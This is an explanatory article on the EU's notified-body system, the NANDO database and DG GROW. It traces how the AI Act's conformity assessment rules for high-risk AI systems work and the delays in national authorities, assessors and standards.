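# DG GROW, the EU's notified bodies and the AI Act

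## Notified bodies, DG GROW and NANDO before the AI Act

A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has appointed to check certain products before they go on sale. Most are private testing and certification companies. They examine lifts, pressure vessels, pacemakers and many other products whose failure could hurt people. DG GROW, the European Commission's department for the internal market and industry, looks after the common rules for these bodies and runs NANDO (New Approach Notified and Designated Organisations), the database that lists them. The AI Act of 2024 extended the system to some AI systems.

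Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets the legal requirements before it is sold or used. Any organisation that tests, inspects or certifies products is a conformity assessment body. It becomes a notified body only when a country designates it under a particular EU law and notifies the Commission and the other countries.

### The New Approach of 1985

In 1985 the Commission proposed a way of writing product law called the New Approach. Until then, EU product laws had spelled out technical requirements in detail. New Approach laws state only the "essential requirements" that a product must meet on matters such as health, safety and the environment. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the New Legislative Framework* (2022), the EU Court's 1979 Cassis de Dijon judgment inspired this approach. The Court had indicated that protecting such interests was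 the only valid reason for one country to keep out another's products, so common rules needed to cover only those interests. Laws with little technical detail also need fewer updates as technology changes.

The detail moved into harmonised standards, which three European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. The standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer who follows them gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat the product as meeting the requirements the standards cover. A manufacturer who prefers another technical solution has to show that it meets the essential requirements.

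The manufacturer is always responsible for a product's compliance, and puts the CE marking on the product to declare that it complies. For many products the manufacturer also does the whole assessment alone, but for riskier ones the law requires a notified body to take part. EU legislators choose from eight basic procedures, lettered A to H, which range from the manufacturer's own control of production to full quality assurance. Ordinary low-voltage electrical equipment needs only procedure A, while pressure equipment in risk categories II, III and IV needs a notified body.

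A weak point of this arrangement is that every country depends on all the others having chosen their notified bodies well. Notified bodies may work for clients anywhere, and a manufacturer may choose any of them, as the European Commission notes on its web page about notified bodies. The CE marking then allows the product to be sold throughout the EU.

### The 2008 framework

In 2003 the Commission reported a lack of confidence in notified bodies and in the whole notification process. Its 2007 impact assessment found that industry, public authorities and notified bodies themselves doubted whether all notified bodies were competent. Bodies interpreted the same safety requirements differently, and some customers shopped around for a cheap or lenient body. In a public consultation, 60% of participants thought that notified bodies were not monitored enough.

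The EU responded with two laws, both dated 9 July 2008. The first, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008), set up a common system of accreditation, in which a national body formally confirms that an assessor is competent to do stated tasks. Countries had previously run their own schemes, some more rigorous than others. The Regulation requires their accreditation bodies to belong to the European co-operation for Accreditation, an association whose members evaluate one another.

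The second law, the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), consists largely of model articles for other laws to copy, including a full chapter on notified bodies. The articles bind countries and companies only once a product law has adopted them. Future legislators do not have to use them, but Parliament and Council wrote that they had made "a clear political commitment" to do so, with departures where a sector justifies them. They have mostly kept that commitment. The Toy Safety Directive of 2009 was the first to follow the template, and by 2022 the Commission counted 23 product laws that did.

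### How a body gets into NANDO

A company that wants to certify pressure vessels under a law that follows the template must be a legal entity, independent of the manufacturers whose products it assesses. The company, its top managers and its assessors may not design, make, sell, install or maintain those products, or work as consultants on them. The managers' and assessors' pay may not depend on the number of assessments or their results. The company also needs trained staff, suitable equipment and, normally, liability insurance.

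It would usually go first to its national accreditation body, which examines its competence against international standards (EN ISO/IEC 17065 for product certifiers). The certificate has to show competence for the specific EU law involved. The template makes accreditation the preferred route but leaves it optional, though some countries refuse to notify anyone without it.

The company then applies to the notifying authority, often a ministry, of the country where it is established. It describes the activities, procedures and products for which it claims competence, and attaches its accreditation certificate if it has one. Otherwise, it must supply documents that let the authority verify its competence. The authority may not sell conformity assessments or consultancy, and the officials who decide on the notification must not be the ones who assessed the company. A country may delegate the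 assessment and later monitoring of companies to its accreditation body.

If satisfied, the authority enters the notification in NANDO. According to the European Commission's *Notifications of Notified Bodies in NANDO* (2010), a note from the department that preceded DG GROW, the system then sends a preliminary e-mail to the authorities responsible for the same law in other countries and gives them access to the file. They and the Commission have two weeks to object if the body has an accreditation certificate, and two months if it has none. Without a certificate, they have to judge the supporting documents themselves, which are generally in the language of the notifying country.

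If nobody objects, the notification appears on the public website and a final e-mail goes out. An objection suspends the notification until the countries concerned settle the matter, with input from the Commission. The company may act as a notified body only after the period has passed without objection. The Commission gives it a single identification number, even if it works under several laws, and lists it with the tasks its notification covers.

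The authority that notified the body must keep monitoring it, and must restrict, suspend or withdraw the notification if the body no longer meets the conditions. The objection period reopens if the notification's scope widens or the body switches between accredited and non-accredited status, but not if the scope narrows, a suspension ends or documents are routinely renewed.

Countries therefore decide whether a body is competent. DG GROW maintains the framework and the database, and the Commission can object to a new body, as any country can. Once a body is notified, the Commission must investigate if it doubts the body's competence or someone else raises a doubt, and the country must provide the relevant information on request. If the Commission finds that the body doesn't meet the requirements, it asks the country to correct the problem, if necessary by withdrawing the notification. The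 2008 template doesn't let the Commission remove the body on its own.

A NANDO entry shows that a country has vouched for a body's ability to perform the listed tasks and that no unresolved objection blocked the notification. It does not show that the Commission has endorsed the body's quality or that any particular certificate is sound. In the European Commission's *The functioning of NANDO with regard to providing accurate information* (2015), DG GROW called the database "an informative tool" and put full legal responsibility for designation on the countries.

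A 2014 survey of NANDO found more than 800 notifications last updated before 2007, all of unlimited duration. Some other entries ran until 31 December 2099. Notified bodies complained that rivals with no visible end date had an advantage in the market. DG GROW responded by giving every entry an internal review date, at most five years ahead, with automatic reminders to the authority six, three and one months before. If the authority still sends nothing, the website flags the entry and the Commission asks the country for evidence that the body remains competent.

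### The PIP affair and the Schmitt ruling

The best-known failure of a notified body's checks involved medical devices. In 2010 the French authorities established that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, had for several years been making breast implants with industrial silicone, which its notified body, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, had not approved. The implants harmed thousands of women around the world.

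One of the patients was Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received her implants in Germany in 2008. She had them removed after the discovery, according to Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*. PIP had become insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland. In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the European Court of Justice what the 1993 medical devices directive required of a notified body.

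On 16 February 2017, the European Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through the manufacturer's business records. If it had evidence that a device might not comply, however, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. According to the law firm Bristows' *Case analysis Elisabeth Schmitt v TUV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, the Court left notified bodies an appropriate degree of freedom in how they worked, subject to a general obligation of due diligence.

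On that reading, a manufacturer that hid the evidence well could deceive a notified body that had done everything the directive required. The fault therefore lay at least partly in the rules, and not only in how one company applied them. But the EU had never brought the 1993 directive into line with the 2008 template, so the affair is poor evidence about how well the template works.

### Stricter designation and a shortage of bodies

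The PIP scandal, along with problems with metal hip joints and surgical meshes, pushed the EU to replace its medical device laws. Two 2017 regulations, one for medical devices and one for in vitro diagnostics such as blood tests, made it much harder to become a notified body. A joint assessment team of Commission and national experts now examines each applicant alongside the national authority, which still makes the decision. Bodies designated under the old directives needed a new designation.

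The number of notified bodies under the old medical devices directive fell from 75 at the start of 2013 to 53 at the start of 2017, according to NANDO data in the European Commission's 2022 evaluation. Under the new regulation there were 8 at the start of 2020 and 17 a year later, a few months before the rules took effect in May 2021. The COVID-19 pandemic had delayed that date by a year.

The delay came largely from designation, which has taken an average of 1,041 days for medical devices and 1,166 for in vitro diagnostics, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* of the two regulations (2025). The most recent successful applicants took 745 and 686 days. The two longest stages did not involve the joint teams. One was the on-site check of the applicant's plan for correcting faults, with a median of 245 days for medical devices. The other was the wait between the joint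 team's opinion on that plan and the national authority's decision, with a median of 197.

Meanwhile, manufacturers needed new certificates even for products already on the market, and there were too few notified bodies to issue them. The EU repeatedly postponed the deadlines because it feared hospitals would run short of devices. Under certain conditions, manufacturers now have until December 2027 to get high-risk devices certified and until December 2028 for medium-risk ones.

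By October 2025 NANDO listed 51 notified bodies for medical devices, which the Commission considered comparable to capacity under the old directives. Of these, 45 had been designated before. Rebuilding the supply of assessors took most of a decade even though nearly all of them already had experience. That is not an encouraging precedent for AI, where there are no experienced assessors to start with.

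It is hard to say whether the stricter entry test made devices safer. The Commission recorded no major safety crisis since the regulations came in, but found that clinical evidence and its effect on safety remained difficult to judge. It did find that national authorities still supervise their notified bodies in different ways and with different results, and that manufacturers were more likely to disagree than agree that assessments had become more uniform.

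### What the 2022 evaluation found

The European Commission's 2022 evaluation is the fullest assessment of product law in general. DG GROW led it and so was judging a framework it is responsible for, although outside consultants did the supporting study. Much of the evidence is opinion from companies, notified bodies and authorities with a stake in the outcome.

Overall, the Commission concluded that the rules were robust enough to ensure that notified bodies were competent, and 106 of 135 respondents to its targeted survey agreed at least to a moderate extent. The Commission also cited data from NANDO, which recorded only two to four suspended or withdrawn notifications a year between 2010 and 2012. The number was 72 in 2013 and 160 in 2016, then between 28 and 40 a year up to 2020. The Commission took the rise as a sign that authorities had tightened their supervision.

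The figures support this less strongly than they appear to, though it may be right. NANDO had no category for suspensions before 2013, so part of the jump could reflect a change in record-keeping. In 2016, a dozen new directives began to apply in place of older ones, which may have led authorities to withdraw entries for reasons unrelated to the bodies' competence.

The clearest fault was outsourcing. A notified body may subcontract tests and examinations, but not everything it does. The limit is less certain, and only about a quarter of survey respondents thought the framework largely clear on what staff and work a body must keep in-house. In marine equipment, Commission officials found that some non-EU companies had set up letterbox subsidiaries in the EU and had them notified. Some of these had one employee or none in the notifying country, and the parent company did the work abroad.

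Accreditation did not prevent this. In 2020 market surveillance authorities and industry associations questioned how one accredited body was certifying protective face masks during the pandemic. It had outsourced nearly all its work, and a high number of safety alerts suggested that quality was suffering. After the Commission wrote to the accreditation body, the notification lapsed on its expiry date. The Commission thought authorities could solve most such problems by applying the existing rules properly, since they may refuse any subcontracting they cannot monitor. It left open whether more precise rules were needed, a question for the revision now planned as the European Product Act.

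The other main criticism concerned notified bodies without accreditation. They accounted for 464 of the 2,589 entries that the Commission counted in June 2022, or 18%. (The Commission called these entries "bodies", but many were probably separate notifications of the same body, because another count a few months earlier gave 1,649 bodies with 2,424 notifications.) The Commission concluded that the framework did not ensure reliable monitoring of unaccredited bodies. Of 130 respondents, 53 agreed, while 20, including nine national authorities, thought the monitoring reliable. The 53 made up 41% of respondents, not the "majority of stakeholders" that the Commission claimed in its conclusions.

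Consumer and industry associations wanted to make accreditation compulsory. Others objected to the time and cost, and some notified bodies for lifts doubted that it would change much. They pointed out that in Germany the same inspectors audit a body whether or not it seeks accreditation, and only their daily rates differ.

The evaluation also includes a warning about timing from a European association of digital companies. When the Radio Equipment Directive began to apply, the Commission had not yet cited about a third of the updated standards in the EU's Official Journal, the step that gives a standard its legal effect. Manufacturers who would have relied on those standards had to go to a notified body instead. The bodies struggled with the number of requests, and products reached the market later and at higher cost.

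## The AI Act of 2024: which systems need a notified body, and who can become one

The AI Act became law in the summer of 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) has since changed parts of it, including Article 43, which sets out when an AI system needs a notified body. The original text still matters because authorities, certifiers and companies spent two years preparing for it.

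As adopted, the Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk AI systems. For most of the uses it lists, the provider does the assessment without a notified body. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules, and no notified body checks them.

The policy adviser Kai Zenner set out the original timetable in *The EU AI Act*, a 2024 guide to governments' duties. The articles on notifying authorities and notified bodies applied from 2 August 2025, and most of the Act, including Article 43, was to follow a year later. The classification rule for AI in regulated products was due to apply from 2 August 2027. Countries therefore had one year to get assessors in place before the first systems needed them, far less time than designation has taken for medical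 devices.

### What counts as high-risk

Article 6 makes an AI system high-risk in two ways. The first concerns products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

The second way is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or improves work a person has already finished. The provider decides this itself but must still register the system in an EU database.

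### A hiring tool

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Employment is on the Annex III list, and a ranking is meant to influence who gets the job, so the exception for minor tasks would be hard to claim. Article 43(2) then requires the company to use internal control, the procedure in Annex VI. The company may also pay for a private audit, but it can't use a notified body's assessment instead of internal control.

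Under Annex VI, the company checks that its quality management system (its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products) meets the Act's requirements. It reviews its technical documentation to see whether the software satisfies the rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. It also checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match the documentation. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that these checks happen once. They work for Germany's national accreditation body but write in their own name.

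The company then signs a declaration of conformity, adds a CE marking and registers the software in the EU database. It must keep the declaration for ten years. Nobody outside the company has to look at the file before the first sale, but authorities can ask for it afterwards.

### Face identification and late standards

The second example is a system that picks out faces in a crowd and compares them with a database, sold to a private operator such as a stadium. The Act calls this remote biometric identification. According to the definitions in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an unofficial copy of the law, it means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. (Whether the stadium may lawfully use the system is a separate question, on which data protection law also has a say.)

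Biometrics is the only area of Annex III in which a notified body may have to assess the system. Under Article 43(1), the provider can choose between internal control and a notified body's assessment under Annex VII only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where they exist, common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission writes as a fallback. A provider that has applied only part of a standard must use a notified body. If the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the provider needs the notified body only for the restricted part.

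Under the same article, the provider must use Annex VII if no harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available. If standards are late, every provider of high-risk biometric systems therefore has to go to a notified body, including those that would have followed the standards in full. Late standards had already caused the same problem for manufacturers of radio equipment.

The Commission can adopt common specifications when a suitable standard is missing, but the Act makes this difficult. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, the Commission must first have asked the European standards organisations for a standard, and they must have refused, missed the deadline, or delivered something that doesn't match the request or adequately address fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard cited in the Official Journal or expected there within a reasonable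 time. Under the recitals, the Commission should consider whether technical complexity caused a delay before adopting common specifications.

Late standards also make the notified body's job harder. It has to judge the system against the general wording of the Act, without agreed technical criteria, when demand for its services is highest. Once standards arrive, demand could fall sharply, since any biometric provider that applies them in full may return to internal control. This possible fall makes the market a difficult one for a certification company to invest in.

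### Police and migration authorities

The stadium's supplier may pick any notified body designated for the task. If the same system is meant for the police, or for immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority carries out the Annex VII assessment instead. According to Zenner's guide, this is either the national data protection authority or another authority appointed under the conditions of the EU's data protection directive for law enforcement. For the EU's own institutions, it is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

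The recitals on conformity assessment do not explain this substitution. The most likely reason is confidentiality. An assessor may need to see data sets and test results that would reveal how the police work. Elsewhere, the Act protects such information by registering police and migration systems in a non-public part of the EU database and by letting police forces withhold sensitive operational data when they report problems. A public authority also has no commercial relationship with the supplier. But it has to supervise the same system after sale, so it may end up investigating a product it approved.

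The rule replaces the notified body only where Annex VII applies, which means only for biometric systems. Other high-risk tools for police and border authorities, such as software that assesses the reliability of evidence, go through internal control, as the hiring tool does.

A market surveillance authority, the national authority that polices products on sale, may also allow a particular Annex III system into use before its assessment is finished. It must first conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements. It also needs an exceptional reason, such as public security or the protection of life and health, and the Act does not list a long queue at the notified bodies as one.

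### AI that reads medical scans

Software that looks for tumours in medical scans is a medical device and normally needs a notified body under the medical devices regulation. That makes it high-risk under Article 6 of the AI Act. Because the medical devices regulation is in Section A of Annex I, the manufacturer follows the usual medical device procedure under Article 43(3), and the AI Act's requirements become part of it. The manufacturer needs only one assessment and one declaration of conformity, because the legislators wanted to avoid making companies prove the same things twice.

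A notified body for medical devices may also assess a device's AI if the authority that notified it under the medical devices regulation checked, as part of that notification, that it meets four of the AI Act's requirements. Two of these concern independence and two concern competence, including in-house knowledge of AI. Existing medical device bodies therefore have an advantage, but experience with scanners and clinical trials doesn't guarantee expertise in machine learning.

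Cars and aircraft are in Section B of Annex I, so the AI Act's requirements reach them only through later changes to the vehicle and aviation laws. Jacobs and colleagues note that under the original Act, no conformity assessment procedure for those requirements applied to these products.

Tying the AI rules to older product laws has some odd results. Most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment, even in the riskier classes. AI in these devices therefore doesn't count as high-risk under the AI Act and is exempt from the requirements for high-risk systems. Jacobs and colleagues call this a failure of legislative design that needs urgent correction. Machinery law partly avoids the problem by requiring outside assessment for safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour evolves. Most other product laws have no similar rule.

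It is less clear whether AI is high-risk in products such as toys and certain machines, whose makers can avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards. On a literal reading of Article 6 it is not, because nobody is obliged to use a notified body. But under Article 43(3), makers of high-risk products may use such an opt-out only if they also apply standards covering all the AI requirements. That rule would be pointless if the opt-out already took their products out of the high-risk group. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the products must count as high-risk, which seems the better reading. On that reading, late AI standards can push these manufacturers towards notified bodies, as they do with biometric providers.

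### What an Annex VII assessment involves

An Annex VII assessment examines both the company and the system. The European Commission publishes the annex's text on the *Annex VII* page of its online guide to the Act.

The provider first applies to a notified body to have its quality management system assessed. It sends its procedures, a list of the AI systems they cover and the technical documentation for each one. It must also declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body, which makes it harder to seek out a lenient one. The notified body decides whether the quality management system meets the Act's requirements and gives its reasons.

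A further application covers the technical documentation of the particular AI system. Here the notified body has considerable powers:

- It gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where this is relevant, though only as far as its task requires. Access may be remote.
- It can demand more evidence or more tests from the provider. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself.
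- It can get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only as a last resort. It has to show that access is necessary and that all other reasonable means of checking have failed, and it must make a reasoned request. Laws on trade secrets and intellectual property still apply.

The last of these limits could matter a good deal, because a provider that wants to protect its model can argue that there is still another test to try, and the annex doesn't specify who settles the dispute. The notified body can, however, refuse the certificate if it can't establish that the system complies.

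If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. If it fails, the body must give detailed reasons, and the provider must be able to appeal. If a system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again.

Certificates last up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for AI in Annex I products. The notified body can extend them for further periods of the same length after a reassessment. While a certificate is valid, the notified body audits the provider periodically. It may visit the places where the provider designs and tests its systems, and it can retest certified systems. Annex VII sets no minimum number of audits.

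AI systems often change while their certificates are valid. The provider must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance or alter the system's purpose, and the body decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or start a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance and that were part of the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

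### Who can become a notified body

Articles 28 to 39 closely follow the 2008 template, including its notification steps, objection periods and use of NANDO. Each country must have at least one notifying authority for AI. A body already notified under another law can reuse its paperwork. The Act has no equivalent of the joint assessment teams that medical device law requires.

The new requirements mostly concern expertise. Notifying authorities must have enough competent staff, with knowledge, where relevant, of information technology, AI and law, including the supervision of fundamental rights. A notified body must have permanent access to administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI system and the Act's requirements, and who have experience with data and computing. It must also meet suitable cybersecurity requirements, which matter because it may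 hold other companies' training data.

The independence rules in Article 31 resemble the template's, including the bans on product development and consultancy. A notified body must also be independent of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It may still use an assessed AI system that it needs for its own operations. These rules make recruitment harder, because many of the people who understand such systems best work as developers or consultants.

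When Jacobs and colleagues wrote, neither the EU nor any country had set a standard for accrediting Annex VII assessors. The European co-operation for Accreditation had named EN ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, as its preferred choice, reasoning that the assessment goes beyond an audit of management procedures.

A notified body may subcontract specific tasks or pass them to a subsidiary if the provider agrees. It must make sure that the subcontractor meets the same requirements, inform its notifying authority and take full responsibility for the work. It must also publish a list of its subsidiaries and have enough expertise of its own to evaluate outsiders' work. The Act doesn't specify how much of the work the body must do itself, a question that the Commission's 2022 evaluation had already found troublesome in other sectors.

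Before it restricts, suspends or withdraws a designation, the notifying authority must investigate and hear the notified body's side. The body then has ten days to tell its clients about the decision. Within three months the authority must report on how the decision affects existing certificates, and it must require the body to suspend or withdraw any that it should not have issued.

After a withdrawal, the remaining certificates stay valid for nine months if two conditions are met. The authority in the provider's country must confirm that the systems pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and another notified body must take responsibility for them and finish its own assessment within twelve months of the withdrawal. The authority can extend the nine months in steps of three, up to twelve months in total. The certificates can therefore stay valid only if another body has the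 capacity to take over, which is far from certain in a market with few notified bodies.

The Act gives the Commission more power than the 2008 template did. When a country or the Commission objects to a new body, the Commission decides whether the notification is justified. If the Commission later finds that a body does not meet the requirements, and the country that notified it fails to act, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation after a vote by a committee of national representatives.

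The Commission must also set up a coordination group for the notified bodies working on high-risk AI, and the notifying authorities must make sure that their bodies take part. Notified bodies must tell one another about certificates they have refused or withdrawn. A provider that one body has turned down should therefore find it hard to apply to another that doesn't know about the refusal.

### The dispute over self-assessment

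The legislators explained the narrow scope in recital 125 of the Act. They accepted that complex, risky systems call for a procedure involving notified bodies. But the certifiers' experience was in the safety of products such as pressure vessels, which does not by itself equip them to judge the different risks of Annex III systems, such as whether a hiring tool discriminates against women. The legislators therefore limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase".

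This argument is hard to fault on capacity in 2024, since no organisation had yet been notified under the Act, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why only some systems need a notified body. Certifiers had no obvious prior experience in face identification either, yet biometrics got a different rule, presumably because the legislators thought the dangers greater. Even a provider of biometric systems does not need a notified body if it fully applies the standards. Once those standards exist, it is possible that no Annex III system will need one.

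Critics mainly object that most providers of these systems assess their own compliance. Jacobs and colleagues argue more specifically that one inspection can't settle whether a system complies if nobody can fully explain its outputs or if it keeps learning, because its performance may decline and it may become more biased with use. An assessor therefore has to look at how the company deals with such changes. It takes time to see whether the company follows its own procedures, so someone has to keep checking. Annex VII provides for these checks through periodic audits, but Annex VI does not.

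They find a similar gap in some product laws, which let a notified body examine the product without auditing the company's quality management system. Article 43(3) applies Annex VII's rules on documentation, data, tests and access to the model, but not its rules on audits.

The argument is strongest for systems that change after sale. But it comes from employees of an organisation whose business is accrediting outside assessors, and it largely leaves open what those assessors would cost and where they would come from. The other providers must still monitor their systems after sale, and the authorities can intervene, although by then people have been exposed to the system.

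More notified bodies would not satisfy everyone. Jacobs and colleagues report that other scholars object to leaving assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. PIP, the breast implant manufacturer, also had a notified body. Someone who shares this objection would want public assessors, or much closer supervision of private ones. The Act provides public assessors only for biometric systems used by police, migration authorities and EU institutions.

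Article 43(6) allows the Commission to require notified bodies for more systems without a full new law. It can adopt a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block, to bring the other seven areas of Annex III under Annex VII "or parts thereof". For example, the Commission could in principle require outside audits of companies that make hiring tools without requiring a certificate for every tool. Before adopting such an act, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The capacity condition may be hard to meet, because certification companies have little reason to build capacity for assessments that the law does not yet require.

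## August 2025 to July 2026: missing authorities and too few assessors

The AI Act gave every EU country until 2 August 2025 to name at least one notifying authority, and most missed the deadline. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey for the website AI-Regulation.com, found that as of 23 July 2025, 13 of the 27 countries had announced neither a notifying authority nor a market surveillance authority, and 21 had not yet submitted a law to implement the Act.

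Even that probably overstated the progress, because the other 14 countries included Bulgaria, whose plan came from a minor party in parliament, and Germany, whose plan was an unofficial draft from before the federal election. But the researchers relied on public documents, so they may have missed decisions that governments had not yet published.

By 17 June 2026, nine countries had named both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority, according to a list kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on AI safety. Twelve had made partial progress, usually by drafting a law, and six had named neither. The list shows that governments in the twelve had only proposed a notifying authority or had not yet identified one, so 18 countries still had no notifying authority more than ten months after the deadline.

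The delays had ordinary causes. The French government reportedly struggled to divide the powers among existing authorities. Luxembourg's parliament was still reviewing a bill when the deadline passed, and an early election slowed Germany down.

### Three national arrangements

Ireland split the role of notifying authority among the ministers for enterprise and for transport, the health products regulator and the communications regulator. A certifier of medical devices can therefore deal with an authority that knows the sector, but all four authorities need some expertise in AI.

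An Italian law that took effect on 10 October 2025 made the Agency for Digital Italy the country's only notifying authority and gave market surveillance to the National Cybersecurity Agency. Germany plans to give both jobs to its Federal Network Agency. The cabinet adopted the bill on 10 February 2026, but in mid-June both houses of parliament still had to pass it. Until they did, a German certifier such as TÜV Rheinland had no notifying authority for AI in Germany to apply to.

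Some countries rely heavily on their accreditation bodies. Hungary made its National Accreditation Authority the notifying authority, and Sweden and Luxembourg proposed to make theirs one of several. Norway is outside the EU, and the Act does not yet apply there. It planned to leave the technical assessment to its accreditation body but had not decided who would do the notifying. Hungary's arrangement avoids a handover between two organisations, but the people who assess an applicant must still be different from those who decide whether to notify it.

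### No authority, no application

A certification company has to apply for designation in its own country. If that country has no notifying authority, the company can't apply, so it can't issue certificates as a notified body under the AI Act. In a November 2025 staff working document, published by the Council of the EU, Commission officials warned that late designations could keep products off the market or force companies to pay more for a body in another country.

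Certifiers in the nine countries could in theory have served the rest of the EU, but all of these countries except Italy were fairly small. A German or French certifier could set up a subsidiary in one of them, although the letterbox companies in marine equipment show how that can go wrong.

The Act left one year for designations, which was short even where an authority existed. The procedure should be quicker than the one for medical devices because it has no joint assessment teams, but a new authority first has to hire people who can run it.

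Applicants also lacked a common way to describe what they were applying for. A body that can test face identification may know little about software that controls a lift, so its entry in NANDO has to show which AI systems it may assess. In slides for the countries dated 21 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), officials acknowledged that there was no common approach to defining this scope. (The AI Office belongs to DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, so the department in charge of the AI Act is not the one that runs NANDO.)

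The same slides warned of a "risk of a gap in availability of notified bodies" when the high-risk rules started to apply, but did not estimate its size. Naming more authorities can close such a gap if too few bodies have been designated, but not if too few people know how to assess AI or assessors have no standards to work from.

### How many people can assess AI?

In October 2025 Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, told the Commission that a lack of notified bodies would "massively hinder" the application of the AI Act and delay new products. The Act requires notified bodies to employ specialists. Team-NB feared that very detailed qualification requirements would force the bodies to hire many more, according to Taylor (2025) in *Euro Roundup*, a news column for regulatory professionals. The association also expected AI developers to submit incomplete applications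 while the rules remained unclear, which would add rounds of review.

The warning is plausible, but Taylor's account of it includes no figures on staff, training or waiting times. Team-NB also has a commercial interest. In its submission, Team-NB (2025) asked for a way to reimburse notified bodies for their extra costs, and for clear rules on billing manufacturers for repeated tests, incomplete documents and delays. It argued that some bodies might otherwise have to stop working for economic reasons. It also wanted authorities to build on existing designations, which its members already have.

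A reliable count of people qualified to assess AI is hard to find, so estimates of the shortage rest largely on opinion. There are good figures on medical device certification in general. In a survey for the Commission, Gesundheit Österreich (2026), an Austrian public health institute, received answers from all 53 notified bodies for medical devices and in vitro diagnostics. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) covers all 41 of its designated members. Neither is a survey of AI expertise.

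According to the Commission's staff document, many countries wanted the AI Office to take over more supervision because people with the right skills were scarce and the private sector was competing for them. This is indirect evidence of a shortage of assessors, since notified bodies presumably recruit from the same pool as supervisors.

### The standards

The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for AI standards in May 2023 and updated the request in June 2025 to match the final Act. They missed the deadline of 31 August 2025.

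*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026 only the standard for quality management systems had been through a public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can read and comment on a draft. Six other main standards, including those on risk management, cybersecurity, data quality and bias, were still working drafts. Their contents were confidential and could change, so a certifier could not safely train its staff on them.

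To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to publish the six most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote at the enquiry stage. They aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026, too late for the original August start of the high-risk rules. The Commission would then have to cite the standards in the Official Journal.

The Commission tried to estimate the cost of applying the rules without standards. It surveyed companies that had joined the AI Pact, a voluntary pledge to follow parts of the Act early, and received 44 responses. On this question, 20% expected their compliance costs to rise by more than 80%, about 13% expected a rise of 50–80%, and about 27% a rise of 20–50%. The rest gave no estimate. The Commission derived from this an average increase of 34%, or €68 million to €204 million a year across the EU.

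These figures deserve little weight. The percentages imply that only 15 or 30 companies answered the question, and the 34% average can be reproduced only by counting companies without an estimate as expecting no increase. Leaving them out would raise the average to about 57%. The companies were also guessing about rules that did not yet apply.

### An attempt to certify an emotion recognition system

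In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (January 2026), Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald tried to certify the software behind RIOT, an art installation that shows a film and changes the story according to the viewer's facial expression. They had no harmonised standards to use, so they worked from a catalogue of questions about trustworthy AI by Fraunhofer, a German research organisation.

They could find faults in the original software but not fix them, because nobody maintained it any more. They therefore rebuilt it and trained a model to sort faces into four emotions: anger, fear, calm and surprise. They examined two of the catalogue's six areas, reliability and fairness, but did not have time for other areas with a similar level of risk.

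The first model was right about 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but its average confidence was only about 27%, so it barely favoured one emotion over the others. The researchers found this problem only when they ran tests. The original documentation had reported accuracy but not confidence, so an assessor who checked only the paperwork would have missed it.

The training images also came without information on age, sex or race, which made it impossible to check for bias. The researchers used another program to estimate these characteristics from the faces. They then added a third set of images, enlarged the network and trained it on pictures altered to simulate poor light, blur and head coverings.

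The new model reached 68% accuracy, above the researchers' minimum of 60%, and its confidence rose to 79%. They counted this as an improvement in reliability. But if 79% is an average over all the model's predictions, it had become overconfident, because it was wrong almost a third of the time.

Accuracy was 70% for women and 66% for men. It was nearly 70% for white faces, 67% for Asian faces and 62% for African-American faces, differences the researchers considered acceptable. For people aged 70 and over, it was 46%. The researchers found no further training data for this group and accepted the result because older people were not the installation's main audience. They said the problem would have to be solved before the system could be certified for other uses.

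The model passed in both areas, but Autischer and colleagues stress that this does not establish legal conformity, for two reasons. There were no harmonised standards to give a presumption of conformity, and the Fraunhofer catalogue is neither such a standard nor one of the Act's assessment procedures. The Act also sets no minimum accuracy or maximum difference between groups, so the researchers had to choose the thresholds for judging their own system.

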